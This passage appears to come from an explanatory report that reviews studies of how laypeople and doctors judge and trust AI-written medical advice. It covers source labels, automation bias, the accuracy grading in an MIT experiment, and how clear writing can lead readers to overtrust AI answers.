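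They did much better than the MIT participants. In the pooled published counts, they disagreed that the advice was accurate in 58% of their judgments of inaccurate advice, but in only 14% of those of accurate advice. The same calculation as above, counting only disagreement as an alarm, gives a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of about 0.45, so they were more sensitive to errors and leaned much less towards acceptance. Their trust also fell by 2 points on the seven-point scale when the advice was inaccurate, compared with 0.2 points on a five-point scale in the MIT study.

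The errors were much easier to spot, however. The inaccurate advice on heartburn was to "just ignore it", because heartburn is "never dangerous", and 77% of participants judged it inaccurate. One doesn't need to know much medicine to be suspicious of "never". The advice for a headache with disturbed vision was gentler: "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", followed by a suggestion to rest and drink water. Only 42% judged that inaccurate, and 36% thought it was accurate. The results for individual problems were:

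| Inaccurate advice about | Judged inaccurate | Neutral | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Rash | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 42% | 23% | 36% |
| Heartburn | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| Child with high fever | 71% | 11% | 17% |

Denecke and Gabarron report that participants caught the error about heartburn most often, and that the error about chest pain was one of the two they missed most. These figures don't fit well with the researchers' suggestion that false reassurance is easier to detect for problems that people know to be dangerous, such as chest pain, than for rashes and heartburn. The wording of the advice probably mattered more than the danger of the condition, but nobody can separate the two effects with only one inaccurate exchange per problem.

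The design may also have helped participants. Everyone saw the exchanges in the same order, and the inaccurate advice is always numbered second of the three scenarios about a problem. If the scenarios were shown in numbered order, participants had just read good advice on the same complaint, which real chatbot users usually haven't. They also caught the last two errors most often, as one would expect if they were learning what to look for. Denecke and Gabarron judged the advice's accuracy themselves, without having a clinician check it. They also didn't ask about participants' education or profession, so some may have had medical training.

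*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task and got results closer to the MIT study's. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered the same 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors medical questions. Five physicians and ten laypeople then rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written each one. The physicians judged accuracy, completeness, potential harm and other qualities, and the laypeople judged how trustworthy, understandable and easy to act on the answers were.

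The physicians saw clear differences between the models, and rated ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and complete and the least likely to do harm. The laypeople liked all three models about equally. Afolabi and colleagues also compared the ratings answer by answer. Laypeople tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians considered them more accurate, but they found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete.

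Ten lay raters with an average age of about 25 can't represent the public. The differences they missed were also mostly between good answers and better ones. Physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their assessments of any model, so there were few outright errors to catch. The experiment tested whether laypeople notice finer differences in quality, which is harder than rejecting advice to ignore heartburn.

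Neither experiment repeats the MIT comparison with a newer model. That would require a large set of answers containing a current chatbot's own mistakes, physicians to identify the mistakes, and lay readers to judge the answers without first seeing a correct version. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to later models, but this has not yet been tested in this way.

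## Would participants have followed the bad advice if they had known it came from AI?

A participant who called a low-accuracy answer valid would not necessarily have acted on it. In the experiment without source labels, the MIT team therefore also asked participants what they would do after reading each answer. Shekar and colleagues report these averages on the same 1-to-5 scale as before:

| After reading the answer, participants would | Doctors' | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | P |
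|---|---|---|---|---|
| follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 0.094 |
| need to search for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 | 0.10 |
| seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 0.26 |

The P values compare all three types of answer at once, and none is below 0.05, so the team found no significant difference in how willing participants were to follow them. The paper's abstract describes the 3.85 average for bad advice as a "high tendency" to follow it. That is fair for an average just short of 4, but 3.85 isn't the share of people who would follow the advice. The standard deviation was 1.14, so some of the ratings must have been 1 or 2.

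How dangerous it is to follow an answer depends on what it recommends. One of the published questions is whether medical marijuana interacts with two blood pressure drugs and a pacemaker. GPT-3 replied that research was limited and recommended talking to a healthcare provider first, so anyone who followed this advice would consult a professional. The doctor's reply corrected a misunderstanding about pacemakers and noted the lack of trial data but gave no instruction, so a participant could rate it low for "would follow" without distrusting it. Shekar and colleagues don't report these ratings for each answer, so it is unclear whether participants were ready to follow the most dangerous low-accuracy answers or mainly the harmless ones.

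Participants were also about as inclined to look for more information after a low-accuracy answer (3.88) as to follow it (3.85), a finding missing from the headlines. Someone who searches before acting may discover the mistake, but the team didn't ask which participants would do first. The 3.66 score for seeking medical attention doesn't measure "unnecessary" visits, because no physician judged whether a visit was needed.

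### "Imagine you are asking your doctor this question"

All three questions in the table began with an instruction for participants to imagine asking their own doctor. Participants then rated whether they would follow the advice. The researchers had not told them that AI had written any of the answers.

The 3.85 therefore measures how willing people are to follow advice from GPT-3 when they imagine it came from their doctor. It is weak evidence of whether they would follow advice they knew came from a chatbot.

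Participants might have assumed a human author even without the instruction. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, nearly all of them current or past patients. The members read invented patient messages with replies written by either physicians or GPT-3.5. The researchers attributed each reply to the clinician, to AI or to no one, regardless of who had written it. Satisfaction was 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale when they named AI than when they named the clinician. It did not differ significantly between naming the clinician and naming no one, which suggested to the researchers that readers assume a human author unless told otherwise.

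The MIT ratings are more relevant to patients who unknowingly receive AI advice from their doctor than to people who type a symptom into ChatGPT and know that no doctor is answering. Cavalier and colleagues note that some health systems already use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. If a clinician sends a bad draft without correcting it, the patient takes it as their own doctor's advice, which is close to what the MIT participants were imagining. The experiment suggests that many patients would follow such a reply.

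### What the labels changed

The experiment with labels comes closer to the chatbot user's situation, because some of its participants read that all the answers came from AI. The figures that bear most directly on the headlines are at the end of the preprint's supplement, where Shekar and colleagues give the ratings of the low-accuracy answers under each label:

| Low-accuracy AI answers | Labeled "doctor" | Labeled "AI" | Labeled "doctor assisted by AI" | P |
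|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 86% | 88% | 90% | 0.78 |
| Trustworthy | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 | 0.49 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.61 | 3.65 | 3.68 | 0.98 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.69 | 3.69 | 3.83 | 0.61 |
| Would need to search for more | 3.69 | 3.94 | 4.04 | 0.16 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.49 | 3.62 | 3.83 | 0.12 |

Participants told that the answers came from AI were, on average, exactly as willing to follow the low-accuracy ones as participants told that they came from a doctor. This is the study's best evidence that people would follow bad advice they knew came from AI, though it is weaker than it looks.

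One reason is that the team still told participants in this experiment to imagine asking "your doctor". Participants who saw the "AI" label therefore had to imagine asking their doctor a question and getting an answer written by AI. Some may have pictured a doctor reading out a computer's answer, and others may have forgotten the label. Shekar and colleagues don't report checking whether participants remembered it.

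The groups were also small, with 100 participants divided among three labels, or about 33 per label. The published P values imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points for a comparison between two labels, so the identical averages of 3.69 are compatible with a true difference of about 0.3 in either direction. The label didn't have a dramatic effect, but a moderate one is still possible.

The "AI" label may have made people more careful without making them less willing to follow the advice. The average rating for needing more information was higher with the "AI" label than with the "doctor" label for low-accuracy answers (3.94 against 3.69), high-accuracy answers (3.75 against 3.30) and doctors' answers (3.96 against 3.78). None of these differences was significant, and they aren't independent, because the same people rated all three types of answer. A few cautious participants in the "AI"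 group could have raised all three averages.

Labels had a clear effect only on trust. High-accuracy AI answers averaged 4.55 for trustworthiness when participants thought a doctor had written them and 4.10 when they thought AI had (a significant difference, P = 0.013). The average was also 4.10 with the label "doctor assisted by AI", so mentioning a doctor alongside AI did not raise trust. Answers that doctors really had written averaged 4.15 with the "doctor" label, 3.87 with "AI" and 3.75 with "doctor assisted by AI". Only the difference between "doctor" and "doctor assisted by AI" was significant.

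The data don't establish that both the "doctor" label and high accuracy are needed to increase trust in an AI answer. Shekar and colleagues draw this conclusion because the label had no significant effect on low-accuracy answers. But participants on average trusted low-accuracy answers 0.16 points more when they were labeled "doctor" rather than "AI", and with a margin of error of about 0.3, the true effect could be as large as the 0.45 points found for high-accuracy answers. To show that the label's effect depends on accuracy, the team would have had to test the difference between the two effects, and they report no such test.

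### Comparing answers under their true labels

The experiment with labels also allows a comparison that Shekar and colleagues don't discuss. Some participants read doctors' answers labeled "doctor", and others read AI answers labeled "AI". Their ratings show what people think of each source when they know which is which, the sense in which most readers would take the headline:

| Answers with a true label | Judged valid | Trustworthy | Would follow the advice |
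|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors', labeled "doctor" | 86% | 4.15 | 3.85 |
| High-accuracy AI, labeled "AI" | 95% | 4.10 | 3.93 |
| Low-accuracy AI, labeled "AI" | 88% | 3.93 | 3.69 |

Without labels, participants trusted the high-accuracy AI answers 0.41 points more than the doctors' and the low-accuracy ones 0.21 points more. With true labels, they trusted the high-accuracy AI answers 0.05 points less than the doctors' and the low-accuracy ones 0.22 points less. They were also a little less willing to follow the low-accuracy AI answers than the doctors', and only slightly more willing to follow the high-accuracy ones. Validity was the only one of the table's three measures on which both kinds of AI answer still scored higher than the doctors'.

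The differences and the groups are small, and nobody has tested the differences for significance, so they don't show that people trust doctors more. But they also don't support the claim that people trust AI over doctors when they know the source. If anything, readers' extra trust in the unlabeled AI answers disappears once they know who wrote them.

### Larger experiments with source labels

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) tested source labels in two experiments with a total of 2,280 participants, many more than in the MIT study. It was published in *Nature Medicine* a month before the MIT preprint appeared. Participants rated the same advice lower when they believed that AI had been involved, which looks like the opposite of the MIT headline.

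Participants read four short exchanges about quitting smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the replies, and a physician had edited and checked them. Reis and colleagues told one group that a physician had written the replies, another that AI had, and a third, accurately, that a physician had worked with AI. Since everyone read the same text, any difference between the groups had to come from the label or from chance.

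In the first experiment, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities rated the advice as more reliable and more empathetic when they thought it came from a physician alone. Reliability ratings were 0.28 standard deviations higher than with the "AI" label and 0.29 higher than with the label naming both a physician and AI. The labels did not affect how easy participants found the advice to understand.

The second experiment, with 1,230 people representative of the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, repeated these findings and also asked how willing participants were to follow the advice. Willingness was at least 0.31 standard deviations lower when the label mentioned AI. If the ratings followed a bell curve, then about 59% of the time, a randomly chosen participant who believed the advice came from a human would be more willing to follow it than one who believed it came from AI. A difference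 of this size would be about 0.3 points on the MIT scale, which the MIT experiment was too small to detect reliably. Its finding of no difference therefore doesn't contradict the result from Reis and colleagues, who had 410 people per label.

Reis and colleagues also measured one behavior. At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the replies, not knowing that the link was fictitious. In the "physician" group 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% in the "AI" group, and the difference was not significant. People who say they are less willing to follow AI advice may therefore be just as curious to try it. But saving a link doesn't show that someone would follow the advice, and Reis and colleagues don't claim that it does.

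A newer experiment also found that the human source had an advantage, but the content of the advice mattered at least as much. In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg showed 1,502 American adults fictional conversations in which someone asks for health advice (*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, 2026). They told a third of the participants that the advice came from a licensed nurse replying through a patient portal, a third that it came from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, and a third that it came from ChatGPT. The wording of the advice didn't depend on the stated source.

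One conversation was about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, and another was about whether chest discomfort called for a trip to the emergency room. For both topics, the researchers wrote an intuitive version of the advice and a counterintuitive one. The intuitive advice on chest discomfort was to seek emergency care immediately. The counterintuitive advice was to treat it as acid reflux, because other details made a heart attack unlikely. Both versions were meant to be medically accurate. The average ratings were:

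| Advice | Credibility (1–5) | The patient should take it (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| From the human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| From the "AI nurse" | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| From ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Intuitive | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Counterintuitive | 3.12 | 3.12 |

The human nurse scored significantly higher than both AI sources on credibility and on whether the patient should take the advice, and the two AI sources didn't differ significantly from each other. Source and intuitiveness each explained about 3% of the variation in credibility ratings that the other factors didn't explain. For whether the patient should take the advice, source explained about 1% and intuitiveness about 5%. Participants rated counterintuitive advice lower by about the same amount whether it came from a person or a machine.

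The penalty was larger for chest discomfort (0.48 points of credibility) than for eggs (0.20). Landrum and colleagues had predicted this because they expected people to rely more on gut reactions when the stakes are high. A simpler possible explanation is that participants were just being cautious, since going to the emergency room is both the intuitive advice and the safer one. With only one topic at each level of risk, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

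Both research groups excluded people who couldn't name the source they had been given. This makes sense for measuring how a label affects people who have taken it in, but it probably makes the effect look larger than it would be among people who skim. A small line under a chatbot's answer may have less effect than the labels in these experiments.

### A preference for the text

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, place the MIT study among those that found more trust in AI, and Reis and colleagues' experiments among those in which naming AI as the source reduced trust. Both findings can be true, because readers can prefer text written by AI and still trust it less when they learn that AI wrote it. Testing this requires varying the real author and the named author separately, as Cavalier and colleagues did and as Sun and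 colleagues did with a different set of texts.

At Duke, respondents preferred the replies written by GPT-3.5, by 0.30 points for satisfaction and 0.43 for how cared for they felt. They did so regardless of who the researchers said had written the reply, and on every topic, from a prescription refill to a possible cancer on a scan. Yet respondents were less satisfied with a reply when they were told that AI had written it. Both effects were modest, and at least three quarters of respondents were satisfied regardless of the actual or named author.

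Sun and colleagues asked 142 people online to rate answers to health questions. Each participant saw only answers written by health professionals or only answers written by GPT-4. Every participant saw some answers labeled as human and others labeled as AI, without knowing that the labels could be false. Average trust was 3.97 for answers written by GPT-4 and 3.89 for those written by professionals, but 4.04 for answers labeled human and 3.82 for those labeled AI.

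In the Duke survey, participants' preferences depended more on who actually wrote the reply than on the label, but Sun and colleagues found the reverse. One possible reason is that the AI replies at Duke tended to be longer and more detailed than the physicians', whereas Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 match the length of the human answers. Participants at Duke may have preferred the AI replies partly because they were more thorough, and a doctor with more time could also write such replies. Sun and colleagues also showed participants both labels one after another, which may have drawn attention to the difference between them.

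On the whole, people like AI's answers but don't prefer AI as a source. In all four of these research groups' experiments, participants gave higher ratings on most or all measures when the named source was a human professional rather than AI. The claim that people "trust AI over doctors" is right only when readers don't know who wrote the text.

There may be exceptions among people who distrust medicine. Landrum and colleagues measured medical skepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do", and participants who agreed more tended to give the AI nurse higher ratings for competence, though the correlation was weak (0.18). *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Landrum as saying that the more skeptical participants saw the human and AI nurses as equally competent. Landrum also called this part of the work "very exploratory" and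 said it needs to be replicated.

### Would a label protect people from bad advice?

These larger experiments can't show whether knowing the source would have stopped people from following bad advice, because none was designed to include bad advice. A physician had checked the replies that Reis and colleagues used, physicians at Duke had reviewed GPT-3.5's replies, and Sun and colleagues had screened GPT-4's answers for harmful content. Landrum told Dolan that her team had not tested whether people can recognize wrong medical advice from AI.

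A label that lowers trust in all AI advice equally makes people less likely to follow good answers as well as bad ones, so it doesn't improve calibration. In the MIT experiment, trust was lower with the "AI" label than with the "doctor" label, by 0.45 points for high-accuracy answers and 0.16 points for low-accuracy answers. The difference between these two effects could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the label made participants more doubtful of the low-accuracy answers in particular.

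Participants in Denecke and Gabarron's survey also knew that the advice came from a chatbot, yet up to 36% judged a piece of inaccurate advice accurate. About half had used a chatbot for medical advice before, and the researchers found no significant link between this experience and trust in the advice. Nobody in the survey read the same advice under a doctor's name, so we can't tell how many more would have believed it then.

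## Were doctors fooled as well?

According to the January reports, medical experts also rated the AI answers above the doctors' answers and couldn't tell which was which.

The MIT study's evidence about experts comes from comparing nine physicians' ratings of written answers for accuracy, completeness and strength (how definitive the advice was). The team didn't ask the physicians whether they would follow the advice. The paper also reports no task in which they guessed who had written an answer, so it provides no direct test of the claim that doctors can't tell AI advice from a colleague's.

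### The physicians' ratings

Shekar and colleagues call this exercise a preliminary investigation. They recruited six more general physicians from the same two universities as the first four, and didn't tell them whether a doctor or GPT-3 had written each answer. Three received all 150 questions, 75 with the doctor's answer and 75 with GPT-3's. The other three received the same questions with the answers swapped. Each answer got three ratings, and no physician in this group saw both answers to the same question.

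For the comparison, the team used the ratings of three of the original four, who knew the source of every answer. The average scores, out of a maximum of 9, were:

| | Doctors' answers | AI answers | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source hidden** | | | |
| Accuracy | 8.24 | 8.11 | 0.23 |
| Strength | 7.73 | 7.65 | 0.57 |
| Completeness | 7.43 | 7.23 | 0.27 |
| **Source known** | | | |
| Accuracy | 8.12 | 7.00 | below 0.001 |
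| Strength | 7.60 | 7.13 | 0.003 |
| Completeness | 7.29 | 6.29 | below 0.001 |

When the source was hidden, physicians rated the doctors' answers slightly higher than the AI's on all three scales, but chance could explain each difference. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the true gap in accuracy could plausibly be from 0.35 points in the doctors' favor to 0.08 points in the AI's favor, so any preference for the AI answers was probably very small. When physicians knew the source, they rated the AI answers significantly lower on every scale.

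None of the six comparisons supports the abstract's claim that experts found the AI answers more thorough and accurate than the doctors'. The confusion may come from another sentence in the abstract, which states that experts rated AI answers "significantly higher when the source of the response was unknown". This is correct, but it compares the AI answers' blind scores with their own scores when the source was known (8.11 against 7.00 for accuracy). A quick reader could easily think that the AI answers had scored higher than the doctors'. In the results, Shekar and colleagues describe "a bias presented by experts against AI-generated responses", which is the opposite of the news claim. A journalist who relied on the abstract would have had no reason to doubt that experts preferred AI.

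The blind ratings offer an indirect hint about whether physicians recognized AI text. If the six raters had recognized it and shared the other physicians' low opinion of it, they should have rated it lower, but they didn't. They may have rarely recognized it, or recognized it and judged it fairly.

Nine physicians are also too few to represent the profession. The very small P values come from comparing 150 answers of each kind, so they indicate that these particular physicians scored the two kinds differently, but they can't be used to predict how another three would score them.

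### A problem for the accuracy grades

This exercise also raises a problem for the rest of the study, because the physicians who sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy knew that AI had written them. Shekar and colleagues find that experts are biased against AI when they know this, so some of the 66 low-accuracy answers may have received that grade partly because of bias.

The effect could be large. Physicians who knew the source rated the accuracy of AI answers 2.3 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.7 from those who didn't. The published average and standard deviation imply that at most about 20 of the 150 AI answers fell below the three-rater cutoff in the blind ratings. The low-accuracy group had 66 answers. The two numbers aren't exactly comparable, because the 66 is based on four ratings per answer, but blind grading would probably have produced a smaller group.

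It isn't clear which physicians were right, because nobody checked the answers against clinical guidelines or another independent standard. Those who knew the source may have been prejudiced. They may also have read the AI answers more carefully and found real mistakes that the blind raters missed, in which case the blind raters were fooled.

The strength ratings offer some evidence of prejudice. Judging how definitive an answer is takes little medical knowledge and shouldn't depend on who wrote it, yet physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers as less definitive than the doctors'. But knowing the source did not significantly change the gap between AI and doctors for strength (P = 0.08), while the change was clearly significant for accuracy and completeness.

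General strictness is a less likely explanation. The three physicians who knew the source scored the doctors' answers almost as high as the six blind raters did (8.12 against 8.24), so they were harsh only about the AI. But they had graded the AI answers first, in a task described in the instructions as validating AI-generated responses. Physicians may judge answers differently when looking for an AI's mistakes than when reading a colleague's advice.

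The possible bias mainly weakens the 44% figure for low-accuracy answers and the comparison between those answers and the doctors'. If physicians who did not know the source of the answers would have accepted many of the low-accuracy ones, then laypeople were less mistaken than the study's title suggests in rating them about as highly as the doctors' answers.

The comparison between high-accuracy and low-accuracy AI answers is more reliable. The physicians knew the source of every AI answer, so if they marked them all down equally, the scores would fall but their order wouldn't change. Some decent answers would still drop below the cutoff, which would make the two groups more alike and the difference harder for laypeople to notice. Other answers, such as GPT-3's suggestion that lung reduction surgery might help with air trapped under the skin, would be poor even if the physicians hadn't known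 the source.

### When doctors use the advice

Scoring an answer is different from relying on it to treat a patient. To study reliance, researchers usually give clinicians a case and an AI suggestion that the researchers know is wrong, then look for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgment or contrary evidence.

Researchers found the same overtrust in doctors before ChatGPT existed. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing advice that supposedly came from an AI. Wrong advice lowered the share of correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points and the share of correct treatment plans by 29 points, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), clinicians choosing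 antidepressants had an average accuracy score of 0.36 with no recommendation and 0.30 with a wrong one. Correct recommendations raised the score only to 0.38, which wasn't a significant improvement.

*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes two later experiments. In one, from 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues had 457 clinicians in 13 American states assess cases of acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their diagnostic accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than without help. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to correct this.

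The other experiment is a randomized trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, also published in NEJM AI. In Lahore, Pakistan, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Half had access to accurate suggestions throughout. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

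One case was a 55-year-old woman with trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. A blood test had found antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. It cited an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity, but the physicians had never received any such result.

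Physicians with access to the flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for the others. Three of their six cases had a planted error. If those three account for the whole difference and all six count equally, the average loss on each flawed case was about 23 points. As Bihorac notes, everyone took the course, so the trial shows that it wasn't enough but can't show how much it helped.

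A randomized study from October 2026 tested whether physicians on internal medicine faculties treat advice differently when they think it comes from AI. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), an article on the news site Bioengineer.org, reports that they rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed they had. The physicians in the MIT exercise, by contrast, rated AI answers lower when they knew the source. But the October study doesn't show that its doctors were fooled, since the AI's advice may have been as good as the specialists'.

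### Evidence that doctors overlooked

In the experiments above, doctors had to notice an error from their own knowledge or the patient's file. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) let doctors see the AI be wrong about one patient after another. They recruited participants through Prolific and analyzed the answers of 223 people who reported working as physicians, 105 in one experiment and 118 in the other.

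The doctors treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome". An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor saw the AI's classification, decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was worthless, because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

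In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Afterwards, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. In the second experiment, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0. The results were:

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
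|---|---|---|
| **Drug that works** | | |
| Share of patients who got it | 89% | 56% |
| Effectiveness rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| **Drug that doesn't work** | | |
| Share of patients who got it | 78% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

With the drug that worked, the doctors' average rating for the "less sensitive" patients was almost exactly right, but they still withheld the drug from 44% of these patients, or about 13 out of 30. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the average doctor had six or seven fewer recoveries in this group than if every patient had been treated, compared with one or two fewer in the other group.

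The doctors mistakenly believed both that the classification was right and that the useless drug worked. Their treatment choices partly hid the evidence. The average doctor treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover, which looks like success unless compared with the results for the few untreated patients. But this can't explain the ratings for the "less sensitive" group, where the average doctor left 19 patients untreated and saw about 13 recover anyway, yet still rated the drug at 47.

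In the first experiment, the only one in which the researchers asked the doctors what they thought of AI, neither a positive attitude toward AI nor a belief that this AI was reliable had a significant effect on how often the doctors gave the drug.

By design, the doctors' expertise was almost useless because the disease was invented and they had no patient histories to examine. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that doctors who followed the classification could have been sensibly deferring to a tool they assumed someone had already tested. They answer that the recovery rates should still have affected the doctors' effectiveness ratings. This is a fair reply for the ineffective drug, where the ratings were far off.

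The experiments also had no group that received the same classification from a human expert. They show that doctors can stick with a wrong classification despite contrary evidence, but not that the "AI" label caused this. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, members of the public made the same mistakes with a classification that wasn't presented as coming from AI.

### Did doctors resist the errors in skin diagnosis?

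The best-known evidence that expertise does protect people comes from *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. This study also involved MIT researchers but is separate from the Media Lab's. Zewe (2026) reported in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article from MIT's news office, that non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians caught its errors.

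In the preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 laypeople each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the important parts of the image, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model.

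AI assistance raised laypeople's overall accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. With the written explanation, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With only the prediction, the gain was 8.6 points and the loss was 14.6. Overall accuracy improved because the AI was usually right. If people had deferred just as much to an AI that was right less than about 61% of the time, the written explanations would have lowered their overall accuracy.

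The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task, because they had to name the disease in each photograph without a list of options or a patient history. Their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time without AI, and this rose by 21.5 percentage points with AI. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted its errors.

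The accuracy figures don't support a conclusion that strong. The doctors were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A doctor who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but she scores zero either way. The laypeople were right about 70% of the time on their own, so their accuracy could fall much further. Xu and colleagues themselves warn that the two tasks aren't directly comparable.

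To deal with this, the researchers gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. A larger share of students than doctors were "deferential", meaning they answered correctly only when the AI was right. This supports the idea that training helps, but the measure doesn't separate deference from lack of knowledge. Someone who ignored the AI and could name only one disease in nine would probably also miss every case the AI got wrong.

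The doctors' resistance also depended on whether they made their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's. Among doctors who got written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department at Columbia University (DBMI), describes the result more cautiously than MIT's headline does. It reports that the effect of persuasive explanations fades sharply with clinical training, "though not completely".

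### When expertise protects

Since good AI advice is often better than a doctor's first guess, a doctor who rejected all of it would also do badly. What matters is whether doctors reject the right suggestions. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) provides unusually detailed figures on this. Ear specialists and doctors in training diagnosed photographs of the ear, saw an AI's diagnosis and then gave a final one. They first disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments:

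| | Accepted the AI's diagnosis after disagreeing | Final diagnosis correct after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 66% | 42% (11 of 26) |
| Senior residents | 84% | 47% (14 of 30) |
| Junior residents | 80% | 17% (8 of 48) |

When doctors accepted the AI's diagnosis, 96% of their final diagnoses were correct. Professors rejected the AI's diagnosis most often, but senior residents were correct about as often when they rejected it. Junior residents were rarely correct when they overruled the AI, so more skepticism alone wouldn't have helped them.

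With AI support, doctors corrected 384 initial mistakes but changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Only 13 of those 46 changes could be automation bias, because in the other 33 the doctor initially agreed with the AI. But the published counts imply that the doctor was initially right and the AI wrong in only 32 to 46 assessments, so doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis in roughly a third of them.

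Expertise therefore protects doctors best when they know enough about the problem to form their own opinion before they see the AI's, and least when they have nothing to compare the advice with, as with Lyndsay syndrome. But working in a familiar field doesn't guarantee protection. Acute respiratory failure is a real and serious condition, and biased predictions still misled the clinicians who assessed it. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) found no clear protection from clinical experience when 225 physicians worked on cases in their own field with an AI deliberately set up to mislead them.

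The task also affects whether doctors are fooled. The physicians in the MIT exercise only had to judge the answers, and those who knew they were judging AI judged it harshly. A doctor who consults an AI at work is trying to diagnose a patient, and if the AI is usually right, checking every statement usually wastes time. In the Lahore case, doctors needed no special knowledge of ALS to notice that the electromyogram didn't exist, but they did have to go back to the patient's file.

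## Why do errors in AI health answers go unnoticed, and what helps people notice them?

People who ask a chatbot about a symptom at home usually know little medicine and, unlike a doctor, have no patient file to check the answer against. They notice an error only if the answer looks wrong to them or something prompts them to check it elsewhere.

Researchers have suggested several reasons why people often miss errors in AI health answers. The answers are easy to read and sound certain, most readers lack the knowledge to judge them, and little on the screen encourages doubt. Most of these problems have possible remedies. A remedy has to help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, not just lower their trust, but many experiments don't measure whether it does.

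### Clear writing

In the MIT experiment without labels, participants reported understanding both kinds of AI answer better than the doctors' answers. Shekar and colleagues also compared the language of the answers by computer:

| | Doctors' | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' understanding (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 | below 0.0001 |
| Length in words | 46.9 | 43.6 | 40.0 | 0.15 |
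| Emotional tone (−1 to 1) | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Readability (higher is easier) | 24.6 | 20.8 | 30.4 | 0.25 |

High-accuracy AI answers scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher than doctors' answers on understanding, and 0.4 higher on trust. The gap in understanding was the largest for any measure in the experiment.

These results suggest that fluency contributes to overtrust because people take ease of reading as a sign that the content is right. This could explain why participants trusted the AI answers more than the doctors', and why they distinguished so little between accurate and inaccurate AI answers, which were about equally clear.

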